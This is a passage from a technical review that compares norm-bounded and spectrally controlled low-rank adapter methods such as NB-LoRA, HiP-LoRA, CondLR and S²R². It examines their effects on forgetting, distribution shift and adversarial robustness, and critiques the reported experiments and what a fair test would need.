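| 16 | LoRA | 43.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 16 | NB-LoRA, spectral limit | 47.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
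| 16 | NB-LoRA, nuclear limit | 49.4 | 56.8 | 55.6 |

At the lowest learning rate, NB-LoRA leads by about 5 points at both ranks. At rank 16, however, ordinary LoRA gains 14.3 points when its learning rate is raised tenfold, which gives it the best score of all. Wang and colleagues also report that NB-LoRA leads LoRA and DoRA by about 5 points at every rank from 2 to 128, but they ran that comparison at a learning rate of 0.0001, where LoRA has learned too little.

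Much of this lead probably comes from larger training steps. These experiments use AdamW, whose first step changes each trained entry by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient. In NB-LoRA, the Cayley map turns a small change in B̃ into a change about twice as large in B, and the factor of 2 in the formula 2BCA doubles it again. With caps of 1 and an A of the same size as ordinary LoRA's, the same learning rate therefore moves the update about four times as far. The scores at rank 128 fit this estimate, since NB-LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0001 does about as well as LoRA with 0.0005.

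PiSSA also begins with large gradients but has no norm bound, so comparing it with NB-LoRA partly tests the role of the starting point. At a learning rate of 0.00005, PiSSA reduced the training loss about as fast as NB-LoRA, and both were faster than LoRA and DoRA. Fast early learning therefore doesn't require a norm bound. PiSSA also reached the highest peak accuracy on GSM8K in the tests on Llama-2-7B.

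High learning rates give better evidence for the constraint. NB-LoRA takes larger initial steps than LoRA, yet it still trained well at 0.001, where LoRA failed at rank 128. The same thing happened with Llama-3-70B on GSM8K:

| Method | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.2 | 86.2 | failed |
| PiSSA | 83.6 | 79.0 | 41.8 |
| NB-LoRA | 87.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 |

NB-LoRA's best score is 0.9 points above LoRA's, which is about 12 of the 1,319 test problems. The more important difference is at the highest learning rate, where NB-LoRA loses about 4 points and the other two methods become unusable. This tolerance would help a user with little time for tuning even if peak accuracy were the same.

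Longer training had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the whole mathematics dataset at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0005, and NB-LoRA stayed ahead at both. At the higher rate, the norm of its update levelled off near the cap, while PiSSA's grew excessively and its accuracy suffered. DoRA's training was unstable. The cap was restricting NB-LoRA's update here, so it plausibly caused the better result. But NB-LoRA also bounds A and B separately, which could stabilise training too.

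The choice of norm made little difference to the scores. At rank 128, the nuclear limit allows a far larger spectral norm than the spectral limit, yet the two versions scored within a point of each other. Their actual updates may have been similar, because the nuclear version starts with caps of about 1 in every direction. These scores therefore don't establish the effect of a much looser spectral bound.

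Wang and colleagues also compared NB-LoRA with DeLoRA at the same nominal limit of 10, and NB-LoRA was about 10 per cent more accurate. DeLoRA's updates stayed far below that limit, so the test compared a large update with a small one. The result would fit DeLoRA's formula restricting the update too much, but its smaller gradients could also have slowed learning.

### Retention in an image model

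To test retention, Wang and colleagues used ViT-B/16, an image transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They adapted its query and value matrices to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and trained a new classification head. Then they measured how well the adapted model still classified ImageNet.

LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA learned SVHN well, but their ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80 per cent to below 10 per cent. AdaLoRA, which distributes rank among the layers during training, lost less ImageNet accuracy, but still a lot. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices, and NB-LoRA both kept most of their ImageNet accuracy and still learned SVHN, with NB-LoRA doing better on both datasets. The pattern was similar when the new task was CIFAR-100 or Food-101, a dataset of food photographs.

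NB-LoRA limited the adapter's nuclear norm to γ times that of the base weight, with γ between 0.1 and 1.6. Changing γ improved performance on one dataset but reduced it on the other. Even at γ = 0.1, NB-LoRA learned SVHN about as well as the unconstrained adapters, several of which ended with norms more than ten times this limit.

Training only the new classification head, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero, preserved ImageNet accuracy but gave poor results on SVHN. If a very tight bound sharply reduces task accuracy, as the theory suggests, the drop must occur between γ = 0 and γ = 0.1, below the range tested.

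Stopping early would not have solved the forgetting in the unconstrained adapters, because with LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, ImageNet accuracy dropped substantially before SVHN accuracy had finished rising. A lower learning rate might have helped more. The default for adapters was 0.005, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, and Xie and Alanwar found with Mistral-7B that halving the learning rate alone can remove most of the forgetting.

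Varying γ changes the size of the training steps as well as the bound, so it does not isolate the bound's effect. The caps multiply the product of A and B, so the same small change in B moves the weights 16 times as far at γ = 1.6 as at γ = 0.1. Some of the better retention at low γ may come from the weights moving more slowly. One could test this by adjusting the learning rate so that the first steps have equal effect at every γ, or by comparing methods at the same SVHN accuracy.

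Wang and colleagues found that NB-LoRA's results in the image tests hardly changed with rank, learning rate or number of epochs, while most other methods except VeRA were highly sensitive to at least some of these. Their score was the geometric mean of accuracy on the old and new tasks. A method with 95 per cent accuracy on the new task scores about 84 if its accuracy on the old task is 75 per cent, but about 22 if it is 5 per cent. A method can therefore look sensitive to its settings because some of them make it forget the old task, even if it learns the new one reliably.

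### A norm cap with fuller use of the rank

Sawada and Goyal started from the observation that adapters use their rank unevenly, which they measured with the effective rank. This is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4, while scaled values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an effective rank of about 1.2. On a mixture of tasks, ordinary LoRA at rank 896 had an effective rank of 361.

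A spectral cap can raise the effective rank because it forces a large update to spread out. If no singular value exceeds δ, then the sum of σi⁴ is at most δ² times the sum of σi², so

(sum of σi²)² / (sum of σi⁴) ≥ (sum of σi²)/δ².

The left side never exceeds the effective rank, and the sum on the right is the squared Frobenius norm. So with δ = 1, an update with a squared Frobenius norm of 500 must have an effective rank of at least 500. Sawada and Goyal combined NB-LoRA's cap with a loss term, weighted by λ, that rewards a larger Frobenius norm.

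The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with instructions and answers in Hausa. The adapters had rank 896 and a spectral cap of 1, and covered one matrix in each of the model's 24 layers. The measure of retention was perplexity on Wikipedia text and on program code, where lower is better.

| Method | Effective rank | Hausa training text | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
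| Ordinary LoRA | 341 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 4.00 |
| NB-LoRA | 504 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 4.07 |
| NB-LoRA, λ = 0.1 | 664 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 4.11 |
| NB-LoRA, λ = 1 | 814 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Full training of the same matrices | 806 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 4.24 |

The cap improved retention of Wikipedia text but slightly worsened retention of code and the fit to the Hausa data. The Hausa figure is a running average over training batches, so it does not measure how well the model handles new instructions. The 1.0-point gain on Wikipedia is also uncertain. In a separate test of training schedules, ordinary LoRA fitted the Hausa data almost identically but scored 21.8 on Wikipedia, so variation between runs could be nearly as large as the gain.

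Adding the reward for a larger Frobenius norm improved Wikipedia retention further. This suggests that forgetting depends on how an update is distributed across directions, not only on its total size.

The paper's main method raises effective rank without a norm cap by adding a penalty to ordinary LoRA. With a penalty weight of 1, effective rank on Hausa was 668, close to the 664 that NB-LoRA reached with λ = 0.1. The uncapped adapter did better on all three measures, with 22.8 on the Hausa training text, 18.7 on Wikipedia and 3.73 on code. This suggests that the benefit does not require the cap. However, the penalty began at step 400, whereas NB-LoRA's cap applied from the start, and timing had a clear effect in the schedule test. There, applying a penalty of 0.1 from the first step worsened training perplexity from 22.6 to 24.7, while starting the same penalty at step 400 gave 22.4.

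### When the rank is too high

NB-LoRA looked better when Sawada and Goyal trained the same model on a mixture of GSM8K, Czech–English translation and Hausa. Each row below averages three runs. The GSM8K and translation columns show perplexity on held-out text.

| Adapter | Rank | Training | GSM8K | Translation | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 896 | 4.77 | 1.93 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 5.82 |
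| NB-LoRA | 896 | 4.40 | 1.81 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 4.40 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 512 | 4.38 | 1.81 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 4.18 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 128 | 4.61 | 1.77 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 4.01 |

At rank 896, the norm cap improves every measure by more than the variation between runs. But reducing ordinary LoRA's rank to 512 gives almost exactly the same improvement. At rank 128, ordinary LoRA fits the training data less closely than NB-LoRA at rank 896, but does better on all four held-out measures.

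Rank 896 is the largest rank the adapted matrices can have. At this rank the adapters contain about 124 million trainable parameters, more than the roughly 105 million in the matrices themselves. The translation results suggest overfitting. TinyLoRA, which trains a single parameter and so leaves the model nearly unchanged, scored 9.3 on held-out translation, where lower is better. Ordinary LoRA at rank 896 scored 15.0, so training on translation examples made the model worse at predicting new ones.

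The cap therefore undid much of the damage from an excessive rank, as one would expect from Arunan J's theory of excess rank, but it did not outperform a better choice of rank. Testing a capped adapter at rank 128 would show whether the cap still helps at a reasonable rank. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effects of norm and effective rank. Their penalty also had less effect at lower ranks. At a weight of 0.01, it reduced Wikipedia perplexity by 4.3 at rank 896, by 0.3 at rank 128 and by almost nothing at rank 4.

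The two studies of NB-LoRA partly disagree about its hyperparameter tolerance. Sawada and Goyal say that its parameterisation often made training unstable, whereas Wang and colleagues present stability as one of its main advantages. In the mixed-task runs, at least, NB-LoRA was more consistent than ordinary LoRA at the same rank, with a standard deviation in Wikipedia perplexity of 0.07 against 1.06.

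### Restricting changes to the main directions

Chen and Tan report better retention and higher task accuracy from HiP-LoRA, which penalises changes to the leading singular directions of W0 but does not cap the rest of the update. They trained separate adapters on Llama-3.1-8B for general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (ScienceQA). All methods used rank 16 and adapted only the attention layers, and each result averages three runs. HiP-LoRA also used 32 principal directions per matrix. The last column gives the average fall in score, in percentage points, on tests outside the adapter's subject.

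| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | ScienceQA | Fall on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 37.3 | 55.6 | 29.5 | 92.3 | 12.3 |
| Proj-LoRA | 37.4 | 55.1 | 29.1 | 92.1 | 8.9 |
| PiSSA | 38.7 | 56.6 | 30.9 | 93.6 | 7.1 |
| HiP-LoRA | 39.4 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 94.1 | 4.9 |

HiP-LoRA raised held-out accuracy by about 2 points over ordinary LoRA on every task and cut forgetting by more than half. Its accuracy lead over PiSSA was 0.4 to 0.8 points, with standard deviations of about 0.3 to 0.7. The difference in forgetting was larger relative to the variation between runs.

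Proj-LoRA is the most informative baseline because it resembles HiP-LoRA with the principal part deleted. It removes every component of the update along the 32 main directions of W0. Forgetting was 3.4 points lower than with ordinary LoRA, and task accuracy was almost the same. Allowing limited changes along those directions, as HiP-LoRA does, reduced forgetting by a further 4 points. Keeping the adapter away from the main directions therefore explains only part of HiP-LoRA's improvement.

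PiSSA forgot less than Proj-LoRA, even though PiSSA starts training in the main directions and Proj-LoRA avoids them. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Tan's explanation that changes along those directions cause forgetting. PiSSA's ranking also varies between studies. It lost nearly all its ImageNet accuracy in the vision tests, and in Sawada and Goyal's mixed-task test its Wikipedia perplexity was 21.6, worse than ordinary LoRA's 19.6. Differences in model, rank and learning rate could explain the disagreement, so one study's ranking of methods may not hold in another setting.

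HiP-LoRA also had more settings to tune than ordinary LoRA. Chen and Tan searched six penalty strengths and four values of γ, which adds up to 24 combinations. Its penalty is not a norm limit, so the results are better evidence for controlling where an adapter acts than for bounding its update.

The HiP-LoRA adapters were also easier to combine. When Chen and Tan added several separately trained adapters to one model, the average score fell by 20.2 points with LoRA and 5.4 with HiP-LoRA. TIES-Merging, a method designed to reduce conflicts, cut these losses to 13.8 and 4.7 points. With that method, 38 per cent of LoRA merges scored below nine-tenths of the single adapter's result, compared with 4.5 per cent of HiP-LoRA merges. This is also a form of retention, but of abilities the adapters have just learned.

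Wi and Park likewise report that SCLoRA improves task performance and retains more pretrained knowledge. Its clipping is closer to a norm bound than HiP-LoRA's penalty is, but SCLoRA also concentrates its changes on particular components of W0. Attributing the gains to clipping would require comparing SCLoRA with an otherwise identical adapter that has no limit on its singular values.

### Distribution shift

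Zhang and colleagues tested LARGO's accuracy under distribution shift on ImageNet and on DomainNet, which contains images of the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They report that LARGO was more accurate than competing methods on the shifted images and competitive with them on images like those in training. They say the constraint improved performance under shift without substantially reducing accuracy on the original distribution.

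LARGO changes the initialisation as well as the constraint, setting A and B from the singular directions of W0 with the singular values scaled down. Zhang and colleagues present this initialisation as a way to preserve the pretrained model's robustness, so it could produce part of the gain on its own. An ordinary LoRA adapter with the same initialisation would be the right baseline for judging the learned radii.

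The radii may also do little to restrict the update. They have no fixed cap, and the training loss does not penalise large values, so they can grow if larger changes fit the training images better.

Staying close to the pretrained weights is not enough for good accuracy under shift: Li and colleagues got poor results when they trained only a new final layer. Too tight a bound can prevent the model from learning features that the new task needs in every style.

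## Experiments: adversarial and perturbed inputs

No one appears to have published an experiment that compares attacks on the same fine-tuned model with and without a norm bound on its adapter. Wang et al. and Wi and Park tested bounded adapters for task performance and forgetting, but not for robustness to altered inputs. The case that a bound reduces adversarial sensitivity therefore depends on similar methods. The closest one penalises the norms of LoRA adapters in language models. Others control the singular values of weights that have low rank throughout, or limit the norm of every weight in a network trained from scratch.

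### Language models with altered prompts

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* tests LoRA adapters on summarising articles that contain errors or have been reworded. Its method, S²R², adds two terms to the ordinary training loss.

One loss term trains the model to process a clean article and an altered copy in similar ways. It divides the summary into segments at punctuation marks, averages the model's internal vectors over each segment, and penalises differences between matching segments of the two versions. Segments that change most get more weight, because one wrong name or conclusion can spoil an otherwise unchanged summary.

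The other term penalises the adapters on the query and key matrices:

λ × the sum over layers of (‖BQ‖‖AQ‖ + ‖BK‖‖AK‖),

where the norms are Frobenius norms. If an alteration moves an input vector by e, the query moves by W0e + ΔWe. Shrinking ΔW reduces only the second part of this change. The penalty also sets no maximum, so S²R² guarantees no bound on either the update or the full weight.

The experiments compare S²R² with R3F and SMART, two other methods that train a model to give consistent outputs. All three use LoRA. The articles are altered by adding random typing errors and deleting words, by replacing words with synonyms, and by machine paraphrasing. In the table, "change in meaning" is 1 minus a similarity score between the summaries of the clean and altered articles. "Adapter complexity" grows with the squared norms of A and B. Lower values are better throughout. The table leaves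 out R3F, whose summaries changed in meaning more than SMART's in three of the four settings.

| Model and dataset | Method | Change in meaning | Share of words edited | Adapter complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | SMART | 0.182 | 0.387 | 203 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | S²R² | 0.196 | 0.404 | 78 |
| BART, XSum | SMART | 0.222 | 0.435 | 149 |
| BART, XSum | S²R² | 0.214 | 0.488 | 91 |
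| T5, PubMed | SMART | 0.609 | 0.646 | 1,001 |
| T5, PubMed | S²R² | 0.178 | 0.120 | 774 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | SMART | 0.488 | 0.390 | 462 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | S²R² | 0.553 | 0.455 | 58 |

S²R² reduced the adapters' norms in every setting, but the summaries became much more stable only with T5, where the reduction was smallest. On Mistral-7B, adapter complexity fell by 87 per cent and the summaries became less stable. Four settings with different models are not enough to establish whether smaller norms were the main source of stability, but the results give no sign that they were.

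The paper does not separate the effects of the norm penalty and the segment loss, and leaves tests of each one alone to future work. It also includes no ordinary LoRA adapter as a baseline, so its results do not show how much either term helps.

Two of the paper's summary figures make S²R² look better than the detailed results do. On CNN/DailyMail, the paper reports that S²R² lost 81 per cent less ROUGE-L than SMART, where ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary. The average loss behind this claim is 0.0012, but the three separate losses average 0.0026, which suggests that changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Ignoring their direction, the reduction is about 60 per cent. The paper also combines its measures into one risk score:

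0.8 × change in meaning + 0.1 × ROUGE-L loss + 0.1 × share of words edited.

For Mistral-7B, it gives S²R² and SMART the same score, 0.442. The formula actually gives S²R² about 0.495, the worst of the three methods.

In the T5 experiment, typing errors and deletions reduced the ROUGE-L score of S²R² by 32 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for SMART. The paper suggests that some of this loss reflects valid rewording, but only about 8 per cent of the words changed, so rewording can explain little of it. The results tables give no ROUGE-L scores for clean articles, which makes high consistency hard to interpret, because a model that wrote almost the same summary for every article would also be highly consistent.

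S²R² did better when the test articles came from a different dataset. After training on CNN/DailyMail, its risk score on PubMed was 0.194, compared with 0.333 for SMART. After training on XSum, its score on CNN/DailyMail was 0.270, compared with 0.339. These are the best results for the method as a whole, though they may be due to the segment loss. The paper's complexity-adjusted score is weaker evidence because it includes the adapter norms that S²R² penalises, so a method can improve that score without making any output more stable.

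Tests with random alterations also understate what an attacker can do. If a random choice of synonyms spoils a summary 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try 50 independent choices and keep the worst will succeed about 92 per cent of the time.

### Low-rank weights with controlled singular values

Image classifiers with low-rank weights provide a clearer test of spectral control, although they have no frozen base weight. Their whole weight matrices have low rank, whereas an adapted weight W0 + ΔW usually does not.

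Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) observed in *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* that the singular values of low-rank weight matrices can become very unequal during training. Their method, CondLR, limits the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. At each step it computes s, the root mean square of the singular values, and moves any value outside a band around s to the nearest edge. To keep the condition number at or below 1 + τ, the band extends τs/(2 + τ) on either side of s. With s = 2 and τ = 0.5, it runs from 1.6 to 2.4.

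Savostianova and colleagues use the condition number to limit relative sensitivity, the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the input. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this measure. Limiting the condition number does not bound the Lipschitz constant. For example, a matrix whose two singular values are both 20 has a condition number of 1 but a spectral norm of 20.

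CondLR's bound on relative sensitivity fails for the low-rank matrices the method trains, so the support for CondLR has to come from its experiments. For example, W = diag(1, 0) has condition number 1, so the bound limits its relative sensitivity to 1. But raising the first entry of the input (0.01, 1) to 0.02 changes the input by about 1 per cent and doubles the output, a relative sensitivity of about 100.

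Those experiments attack the networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG16, a convolutional network, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The low-rank networks have half as many parameters as the full-rank ones.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 | ε = 0.006 |
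|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank, ordinary training | 90.9 | 75.2 | 58.5 | 46.4 |
| Full rank, orthonormal columns | 89.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Low rank, no spectral control | 90.0 | 68.0 | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 91.3 | 74.6 | 56.1 | 41.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 91.2 | 75.4 | 62.0 | 52.1 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 90.0 | 72.6 | 59.4 | 48.7 |

Under the strongest attack, CondLR with τ = 0.1 is about 14 percentage points more accurate than the uncontrolled low-rank network, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. Tightening the limit to τ = 0 makes the network less robust than it is at τ = 0.1. However, when the networks have 80 per cent fewer parameters than the full-rank one, τ = 0 is more robust, with 42.4 per cent accuracy under attack compared with 37.6 per cent for τ = 0.1.

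The network with orthonormal columns comes closest to a norm bound, because each of its weight matrices has spectral norm 1. On CIFAR-10, it was no more robust than a network trained in the ordinary way. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it scored 95.0 per cent under the strongest attack, against 93.3 for the ordinary network. The gains from CondLR therefore don't show that limiting the norm alone would help.

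Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the hard limit with a penalty. They write each weight as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and S is a small square matrix. The penalty is

β × ‖SᵀS − α²I‖,

where β sets its strength, the norm is the Frobenius norm, and α² is the average squared singular value. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal, whatever their size. For singular values of 2 and 1, the squares are 4 and 1, their average is 2.5, and the norm is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12.

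This study isolates the effect of spectral control better than the others. The low-rank networks with and without the penalty use the same training scheme, each result is an average over ten runs, and the clean accuracies within each pair differ by less than one percentage point. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under an FGSM attack of strength 0.3, both in per cent. ViT stands for vision transformer. The aerial images come from a dataset compiled at the University of California, Merced.

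| Model and dataset | Full rank | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, aerial images | 94.4 / 55.0 | 93.9 / 43.4 | 94.6 / 53.3 |
| ViT, aerial images | 96.7 / 89.7 | 96.4 / 62.5 | 96.4 / 69.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 35.0 | 89.2 / 28.7 | 89.5 / 32.8 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 95.4 / 32.1 | 95.4 / 30.3 | 94.7 / 38.1 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 74.4 / 16.0 | 72.3 / 15.5 | 72.3 / 25.2 |

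The penalty adds 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy to the low-rank networks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In two of the five cases, their robust accuracy also exceeds that of the full-rank network. With the vision transformer on aerial images, however, the low-rank network remains about 20 points behind. These figures use the best-performing penalty strength in each case, so they may be somewhat optimistic if that strength was chosen using the same test images.

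The method also depends on the columns of U and V staying perpendicular. Schotthöfer and colleagues applied the same penalty to what they call LoRA, which has no frozen weight and trains all the factors freely. Its clean accuracy on the aerial images was 88.6 per cent, against 94.6 for their own method, and its accuracy under a weaker attack was 73.8 per cent, against 78.7. When the columns of U and V need not stay perpendicular, penalising S no longer controls the singular values of the product. An adapter version would have to act on the singular values of BA itself, which the QR calculation can find with little compute.

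An update with equal singular values can still increase the spectral norm of the full weight matrix. If W0 is diag(10, 1) and the update is diag(0.5, 0.5), the update has a condition number of 1, but the layer's spectral norm rises from 10 to 10.5.

### Whole networks under a Lipschitz bound

Direct limits on the Lipschitz constant have had a clearer test in networks trained from scratch. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained the two CIFAR-10 classifiers described earlier, which have bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 and clean accuracy of about 45 per cent. (The paper also has the title *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*.)

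Newhouse and colleagues plot accuracy under attack but give no numbers in the text. The constrained classifier is more accurate than the other classifier when the perturbations are large. The average probability it assigns to the correct class starts lower but falls slowly as the attack grows, while the other's falls sharply.

The bounds use root-mean-square sizes for inputs and outputs, which makes them larger than the equivalent Euclidean constants. For 3,072 pixel values and 10 class scores, those constants are about 0.87 and 435. For an image with a margin of 1, the usual certificate gives a radius of 0.82 for the constrained classifier and 0.0016 for the other, measured on the pixel scale that the network receives. The smaller bound could therefore certify a useful radius if the margins were large enough, but the constrained classifier's lower confidence suggests that its margins are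 smaller.

The two classifiers were also trained with different optimisers. The constrained one used Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each weight change, and the other used AdamW. Elsewhere in the paper, Newhouse and colleagues compare several norm constraints with weight decay, training every network with Muon. Three of the constraints came within 1 percentage point of weight decay's clean accuracy. Attacking those networks would have tested the constraints with the optimiser held fixed.

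The loss in accuracy was much larger for language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

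In Newhouse and colleagues' language models, a Lipschitz bound of 10 lowered accuracy by 18 points. Matching the baseline's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large to certify robustness. The model's true sensitivity may be much lower. On one batch of text, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But Newhouse and colleagues report no attacks on these models, so the smaller activations don't show that the model is robust.

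The drop in accuracy depends on the task. A smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60 per cent accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, lower than a published baseline's 1.47, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

These models also differ from ordinary pretrained transformers in having no layer normalisation, using a different attention scale, and replacing each residual sum with a weighted average. Training this design on internet text failed without weight constraints. A low-rank adapter can't make such changes to a pretrained model, so the 18-point drop is not an estimate of the drop an update bound would cause. It does suggest that a useful global guarantee for a language model would require much more than a small update.

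### Training on attacked inputs

The main alternative to a norm bound is adversarial training, which searches at each step for a perturbation within a set size that raises the loss, then updates A and B to lower the loss on the perturbed input. This trains the adapter directly for robustness, whereas a norm bound only limits how much the adapter's output can change when its input changes.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not provide the same protection. Ji (2024) attacked adapted models that match text with images or videos, and their performance fell by about 31 per cent on average. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on clean examples does not by itself make a model robust. In image classifiers, Li and colleagues found a consistent trade-off between robustness and accuracy across seven fine-tuning methods.

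AdvCLIP-LoRA adversarially trains low-rank adapters for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using only a few examples of each class. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (ICLR 2026) tests it on eight datasets with two image transformers that use different patch sizes. The paper reports little loss of clean accuracy and higher robustness than prompt tuning, which trains a few input vectors and leaves the model's weights fixed. It also reports gains on classes and datasets outside the training data.

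A norm bound might also help adversarial training. AdvCLIP-LoRA's convergence guarantee assumes that the loss is smooth, but under LoRA's factorisation it generally isn't when A and B are unbounded. Bounding both factors would make the assumption easier to satisfy, though nobody appears to have tested whether this improves adversarial training.

Schotthöfer and colleagues compared low-rank networks with and without their spectral penalty under adversarial training. They trained VGG16 on aerial images, half of them clean and half attacked with FGSM. At an attack strength of 1.0, the low-rank network reached 83.0 per cent accuracy without the penalty and 89.4 with it, compared with 89.9 for the full-rank network. All three reached about 92.5 per cent on clean images. Without adversarial training, the penalised low-rank network scored only 53.3 per cent at less than a third of that attack strength.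 Adversarial training therefore had a much larger effect than the penalty, which added 6.4 points.

The test used the same attack as training, so it may overstate the protection. A network trained against a single-step attack can learn to resist that attack while staying vulnerable to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Restricting which parameters can change seems to reduce this risk. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) starts from models that are already robust and fine-tunes them with FGSM. The table gives the perturbation sizes, in pixel levels out of 255, up to which training remained stable.

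| What training can change | Stable up to |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 8 |
| Small inserted modules | 12 |
| Bias terms only | 16 |
| Final layer only | 32 |

The paper suggests that limiting the number of trainable parameters protects the robust features of the pretrained model. A tight norm bound could have a similar effect, but the experiment varies the number and location of the trainable parameters, not the size of the update, so it doesn't test this. Stability also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model with only its final layer trainable can't learn new features for the task.

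*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), which proposes adversarial training for parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, explains that the norm used to limit the perturbation determines the direction of the attack. Suppose the loss rises by 3 for each unit increase in one input value and falls by 4 for each unit increase in another. If each value can change by at most ε, the best attack adds ε to the first and subtracts ε from the second, which raises the loss by about 7ε. If the whole change can have Euclidean length at most ε, the best attack is (0.6ε, −0.8ε), which raises the loss by about 5ε. Training against one kind of attack may therefore leave the model weaker against another.

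*LORE* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders often makes early training unstable and reduces clean accuracy. Adversarial training also requires computing an attack at every training step, whereas NB-LoRA's main extra computation is inverting one small matrix per adapted layer.

Another option is to penalise sensitivity, measured by how far the outputs move when the inputs change. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning whole image networks that already resist Euclidean attacks to resist a second kind of attack, which distorts the image's shape. The penalty reduced both the measured sensitivity and the gap between attacked and clean loss. Clean loss fell with or without the penalty, but the worst loss across the two attacks fell with it and rose without it.

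The penalty acts on the network's outputs, so it includes the effects of W0, attention and normalisation. This avoids a weakness of norm limits, which can reduce a layer's norm without making the network less sensitive. However, the penalty measures sensitivity only around the training examples and only for the perturbations that the program finds. Even with the penalty, sensitivity rose during fine-tuning.

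### What a fair test needs

A direct test would train adapters with a range of norm caps and attack each one, keeping the base model, data, rank, optimiser and starting update the same. NB-LoRA also changes the size of the first training steps, so the learning rate needs adjusting to keep those steps comparable. The test should include runs with and without adversarial training, because a cap might help in only one case.

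The attacks used to test robustness have to be strong. FGSM takes a single step using the gradient of the loss at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within a set limit. Repeating PGD from several random starting points can find errors that a single run misses. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, and *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) notes that such attacks have broken many proposed defences.

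Gradient-based attacks should be easy to run on bounded adapters. Merging the adapter gives an ordinary network with weights W0 + ΔW, so the attacker can compute its gradients as usual. A norm bound adds no random step or hidden calculation that would block them.

Large scores can make gradients too small for an attack to use, a problem known as gradient masking. If a classifier separates two classes by a score gap of 20, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss includes a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a common 16-bit number format rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by ten raises the factor to about 0.12, so the same attack may succeed even though the classifier makes the same decisions. A gradient attack could therefore make an unconstrained adapter look more robust than a bounded one with smaller scores. Attacking the score gap instead of the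 cross-entropy loss avoids this bias.

Some simple checks can reveal a failed attack:

- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the permitted perturbation becomes very large.
- A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one.
- An attack that uses the model's own gradients should do at least as much damage as examples made for a different model.

Schotthöfer and colleagues' results pass the last of these checks in one case. FGSM examples made for the penalised VGG16 on aerial images reduced its accuracy to 78.7 per cent, while examples of the same strength made for the full-rank network left the penalised network's accuracy at 92.5 per cent. Their results under another attack, Mixup, are harder to interpret. The penalised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.6 to 81.3 per cent as the attack strength rose thirtyfold. The network may resist this attack unusually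 well, or the attack may be failing to find inputs that the network misclassifies. A more effective attack with the same perturbation size would help distinguish these explanations.

Robust accuracy should also be compared between models with similar clean accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90 per cent on clean inputs and 45 per cent under attack, while another scores 60 and 40. The second keeps a larger share of its accuracy under attack, but the first is more accurate in both conditions. Plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy for each Lipschitz bound would show whether the constrained adapters are more robust at a given level of clean accuracy.

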